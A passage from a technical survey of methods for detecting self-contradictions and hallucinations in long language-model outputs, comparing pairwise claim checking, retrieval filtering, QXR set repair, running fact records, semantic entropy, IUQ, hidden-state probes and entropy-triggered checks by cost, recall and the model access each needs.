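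Detection used 79 times as many tokens as writing the descriptions, which averaged 259 tokens for ChatGPT. The ratio would be higher for a story, because each prompt includes all the text before the sentence being checked.

### The number of pairs

A checker can compare distant parts of a text by splitting it into claims, which are short statements that can be true or false by themselves, and examining every pair. With $n$ claims there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 300 claims, about the number in a typical Qwen3-30B story, make 44,850 pairs. Mündler and colleagues' descriptions contained 1.6 facts per sentence. At that rate, 200 sentences would contain 320 claims, and a 10,000-word story would contain over 1,000 claims and more than half a million pairs.

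If each comparison takes 100 tokens, including the instructions, 44,850 comparisons use about 4.5 million tokens to check a story of roughly 4,000 tokens. A judge that wrongly reports a conflict for one in every 1,000 consistent pairs would also raise about 45 false alarms in a story expected to contain 0.6 real errors.

A model can also read the whole text at once and list the conflicts. This avoids the separate comparisons, but the task quickly gets harder as the text grows. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 22 tasks, one at a time, with inputs of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. On tasks where the number of necessary steps grows in proportion to input length, such as finding the passage that answers a question, the average score fell from 0.910 at the shortest length to 0.788 at the longest. On tasks where the number of steps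 grows at least with the square of input length, such as finding every contradictory pair among medical claims, it fell from 0.851 to 0.511.

Singhal and colleagues also tested block-sparse attention, which saves computation by processing each document separately before the model answers. It barely changed scores on the easier group of tasks, but on the harder group it lowered the average score by 27% at 2,000 tokens and 66% at 32,000. A fast model that is good at looking up facts in a long text may therefore be bad at finding contradictions in it.

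Large models probably do better than these results suggest, since Wan and Chen's judge found every planted contradiction at every distance they tested. But the judge missed most of the errors that models made themselves unless markers directed it to every chapter, so a model can miss many errors in a single reading even if it is capable of finding them.

### Retrieving likely conflicts

A checker can avoid most comparisons by testing only claims about similar things against each other. It converts each claim into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and compares the claim only with the $k$ others whose vectors are closest. With $k = 10$, 300 claims need at most 3,000 comparisons, about 7% of all possible pairs. The system for legal documents described in *LegalWiz* (2025) applies such a filter before testing sentences for contradiction.

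Similarity alone also selects many pairs that agree. *BioDivergence* (2026), a benchmark of contradictions among biomedical abstracts, therefore ranks pairs by a score that includes signs of disagreement. The weights are 0.35 each for similarity in meaning and cues of disagreement, 0.15 for shared entities, and 0.10 for compatible claim types. A penalty based on publication year lowers the total. A pair needs a similarity of at least 0.40 and a total score of at least 0.25, and the procedure keeps at most 10,000 pairs per field.

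A checker can't find a contradiction if its filter has discarded that pair of passages. If the filter keeps 80% of the contradictory pairs and the judge recognises 90% of those, the recall is 72%. The contradiction about Dorian's eyes is hard to catch because "their matching emerald eyes" doesn't name him, so the two passages share no name for a filter to match. Rewriting the phrase as "Dorian has emerald eyes" would solve this, but the rewriting program needs the information that Dorian is Kael's twin.

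Retrieval works on collections that are too large for checking every pair of facts. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes CLAIRE, an agent that searches for related facts and presents possible conflicts to a human reviewer. The paper estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in Wikipedia conflict with something else in the encyclopedia.

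A monitor can also tell the model which passages are related and give it all of them at once. *ContraVis* (2026), a tool for reviewing contracts, builds a graph that links paragraphs when one refers to another or their meanings are related, then passes the whole graph to a language model in one step. Building the graph took under five seconds for contracts of 208 to 517 paragraphs, and detection with GPT-4.1 cost between $0.21 and $0.82 per contract. Checking all 133,386 pairs of paragraphs in a 517-paragraph contract would cost about $13, even at a hundredth of a cent per pair.

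### Conflicts that no pair reveals

Even a perfect check of every pair of statements would miss some inconsistencies. If a text says that a captain leads forty soldiers and loses fifteen, twenty and twenty of them in three battles, any two of these four statements can be true together. The conflict appears only when the checker adds up all the losses.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proposes a method called QXR for such cases. QXR uses a language model to check whether a whole set of claims is consistent. If it isn't, QXR splits the set in half and checks each half. If one half is inconsistent by itself, the search continues there. If both are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from each, so QXR keeps one half as background while it narrows down the other. The search ends with a minimal conflict, a group of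 claims that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. QXR then deletes as few claims as it can to break the conflicts it has found, and repeats the process until the model detects no more.

Finding a conflict among $k$ of $N$ claims takes on the order of $k \log N$ queries if the judge is always right. For two claims among 300, that means a few dozen queries, though many of them contain a large share of the 300 claims.

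He and colleagues tested QXR on sets of about 30 claims and measured how well it kept the valid ones. In sets built from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the valid claims when it had to pick the largest consistent subset in one step, and 97% with QXR. These sets averaged 28 claims, of which about four had to be deleted. Deleting nothing would therefore give an F1 score of about 0.92, higher than six of the seven models achieved in one step. QXR scored between 0.96 and 0.98. On sets built from another dataset, FEVER, Opus did slightly better without QXR.

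It's unclear whether this would work for a whole story. QXR starts searching only if the model labels the full set inconsistent, and detecting one conflict among 300 claims is probably harder than detecting four among 28. Also, every contradiction in the VitaminC sets was between two claims, so these results don't show how well QXR finds violated totals.

### Keeping a running record

A program can detect contradicted details and inconsistent totals by recording facts as it reads the story. It stores each fact under the person or thing it describes, for example "Dorian, eye colour: blue, paragraph 6". When it later extracts "Dorian, eye colour: emerald", it finds the earlier entry and reports a conflict. It can also subtract each battle's losses from the captain's forty soldiers. Because it can list promised events and report any still open at the end, it is one of the few methods that could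 detect a dropped commitment.

*LongHarness Bench* (2026) includes a task where such a record helps. An AI agent receives 700 memos with 2,500 statements and must find the 15 memos that conflict with the rest. One memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, another says she is scheduled for Monday at 9 a.m., and a third says the course's teacher is scheduled for Friday at 2 p.m. Detecting the conflict requires all three memos, and 2,500 statements form about 2.6 billion groups of three. An agent that builds a table of who teaches what and when has to read the memos only once. An agent that searches again for each suspicious claim may reread the same memos many times and still miss the connection.

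Monitors that compare extracted facts are weakest at the extraction step. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes a system that extracts events and dates from legal documents. Its contradiction detector found all five planted conflicts in a development set, with no false alarms, but missed others in further tests. Every miss came from the extraction step, which omitted one event and named another in Dutch in one run and in English in the next. The same naming problem arises whenever a story calls Dorian "the prince" or "Kael's twin".

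A record also has to distinguish permanent facts from temporary ones. Dorian's eye colour should stay the same, but a sword can change owners, so the record must include when each entry was true. Even then, the program may flag a character's lie as an error.

### Comparing the meanings of several answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. A program samples $n$ answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, give the version that needs no token probabilities. If $C_k$ is one of $M$ clusters, then, in bits:

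$$\mathrm{DSE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{|C_k|}{n}\log_2\frac{|C_k|}{n}$$

Suppose a model reads the first sixteen paragraphs of Dorian's story and answers a question about his eye colour five times: "blue", "They are blue", "His eyes are blue", "emerald" and "They are emerald". The answers form two clusters, one of three and one of two, so the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. If the program treated every wording as a different answer, the entropy would be 2.32 bits. Token entropy can rise when "blue" and a synonym would both be right, and clustering solves this problem by grouping answers with the same meaning.

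Semantic entropy doesn't solve the problem of confident mistakes. If the model gives "emerald" a probability of 90%, most samples will agree with each other and the entropy will be low, even though those samples contradict paragraph 6.

Semantic entropy also becomes less informative as answers get longer, because long answers rarely mean exactly the same thing. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, the correlation between answer length and the number of clusters of meaning was 0.83. Once each of $n$ answers has its own cluster, the formula always gives $\log_2 n$, so ten complete stories would score 3.32 bits whether or not any of them contradicted itself.

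Newer methods avoid this by scoring individual claims. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) samples five long answers, splits them into claims, and calculates the share of the five answers that supports each claim. It then turns each claim into up to three short questions, which the model answers three times each without the long answer in its context. The more these short answers conflict with the claim and the claims before it, the less confidence IUQ assigns to the claim. It also lowers its confidence in the claims that follow, since they may depend on the same mistake.

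The table gives the AUROC for detecting false claims, averaged over the five models for which token entropy was available:

| Score | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy | 0.638 | 0.543 |
| Share of sampled answers that support the claim | 0.853 | 0.726 |
| IUQ | 0.887 | 0.742 |

With GPT-4o included, IUQ averages 0.864 and 0.740. Most of the improvement over token entropy comes from comparing the five long answers, and the questions add only 0.02 to 0.03.

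Asking the model separately about a claim can reveal uncertainty that comparing sampled answers partly misses. Llama-3.3-70B described the racing car designer Rory Byrne as an Irish architect and invented a firm, a tower and two awards for him. Three of the five sampled answers supported the claim that he was an architect, so comparing them partly confirmed the mistake. When asked separately for his profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

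All 11 claims in that biography were false but consistent with each other, so IUQ correctly rated them as unreliable, while a consistency test should have found nothing wrong. On fiction, IUQ would probably rate nearly every invented detail as unreliable, because a model that hasn't been given the story can't predict the colour of Dorian's eyes. The method could be adapted by giving the model the first sixteen paragraphs and comparing its answers with paragraph 17. That would test whether the text is consistent, although a model in the overridden state might still answer "emerald".

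IUQ also used about 254,000 tokens per topic, 190 times as many as it took to write the five answers. This excludes the step that checks claims against Wikipedia, which is needed only for evaluation. Splitting the answers into claims took only about 2,900 of these tokens, so extracting facts for a running record should take far fewer tokens than questioning the model about each one.

### Signals inside the model

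Guo and colleagues used a linear probe to show that a model's hidden states can contain the right value of a fact even when the model writes a wrong one. A monitor could use such a probe to read the eye colour stored in the hidden state at "emerald" and report a conflict if that colour is blue. Unlike entropy, this would compare what the model wrote with what it had read, and it would need almost no extra computation.

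Nobody appears to have tested such a monitor on contradictions within long outputs, so its range is unknown. Guo and colleagues' probe distinguished between 21 known values, but a story has thousands of possible facts and would need a more general probe. Takmaz and colleagues trained a probe to recognise incoherence, but it worked on texts of only three sentences. Obeso and colleagues trained entity probes to detect factual errors. Attention is another possible signal, because it shows which earlier words influence the current one, but a strong link to paragraph 6 wouldn't show whether the model was repeating the description or contradicting it.

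Once a fact has left the context, no internal signal can recover it unless the fact affected something that remains. A record stored outside the model doesn't have this limit.

### Using entropy to decide where to check

Entropy takes much less compute than careful checking, so a system could run the checker only on passages that entropy flags. The checker would remove most false alarms, but it couldn't find errors in passages it never examined. If entropy flags 50% of errors and the checker recognises 55% of those, the system finds 0.5 × 0.55, or about 28%. With the 20% recall estimated earlier for an entropy monitor on Qwen3-30B's stories, it would find only 11%.

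This calculation assumes that the two steps miss errors independently. In the first example, the combined recall could be as high as 50% if the checker mainly detects high-entropy errors, or as low as 5% if it mainly detects low-entropy ones.

How much computation a trigger saves depends on how the checker works. In a 300-claim story, comparing 30 flagged claims with all the others takes about 8,500 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 44,850. Comparing each claim with only ten retrieved neighbours takes at most 3,000, and doing this only for the flagged claims takes about 300. But if the checker rereads all the earlier text for each flagged sentence, a trigger can increase the amount of reading. Twenty flagged sentences in a 4,000-token story would require reading about 40,000 tokens, while five prompts that each cover the whole story require about 20,000.

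A running record of established facts could make the trigger more accurate by identifying the words that repeat one. However, a program that has the earlier value can compare it directly with the new one, so entropy would add little.

No published system seems to combine an entropy trigger with a contradiction checker. The closest tested example is *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025), a method for conversations. Language models often do worse when a user reveals a task over several messages than when one message contains everything. ERGO calculates the average token entropy of each reply and compares it with the previous reply's. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the model rewrites all the user's messages as one prompt and answers it in a new conversation.

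ERGO raised GPT-4o-mini's average score across five kinds of task, including programming and arithmetic, from 44.3 to 71.8, close to the 73.8 it scored when given each task in one message. GPT-4o's average rose from 51.4 to 75.6, compared with 79.2 when each task came in one message. The scores without ERGO came from an earlier study.

These gains show that resetting the conversation helps, but the evidence that entropy is a good signal for when to reset is weaker. Khalid and colleagues compared ERGO with resets at random times and at fixed intervals, using Llama-3.1-8B and 50 questions per task. On database queries, ERGO raised accuracy by 40 percentage points and fixed-interval resets raised it by 26, but ERGO also reset more than twice as often. On a task that required calls to other programs, ERGO used fewer resets than either alternative and gained 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for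 fixed-interval resets and 4.5 for random ones. With so few questions, that advantage could be due to chance.

ERGO can also recover from an error without locating it, because it discards the old conversation and starts again from a prompt containing only the user's messages. A story monitor can't do this, because a reset in paragraph 17 would delete everything the model had written, including the description of Dorian's eyes.

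### Who can run each monitor

The monitors need different kinds of access to the model:

| Monitor | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | The probabilities of the possible next tokens at each position |
| Surprisal | The probability of each token in the text |
| Hidden-state probe or attention | The model's internal values, usually available only for open models |
| Semantic entropy without probabilities, IUQ, Mündler and colleagues' detector | The ability to request more text from the model |
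| Pairwise checker, QXR or running record | The finished text and any capable language model |

Anyone who runs an open model can use all of these, but customers of a commercial service are limited by what the provider reveals. In 2025, OpenAI's interface gave Khalid and colleagues the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they found made entropy less reliable, especially for short replies. The limit probably matters less for a repeated eye colour, where few words are plausible, than for a new character's name. Access can differ between models from the same provider and can change, so anyone building a monitor has to check it for their specific model first.

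A reader or publisher who has only the finished text can still run a contradiction checker or keep a record. They could also calculate entropy with an open model, but this would measure the open model's uncertainty about the text, which may differ from that of the model that wrote it.
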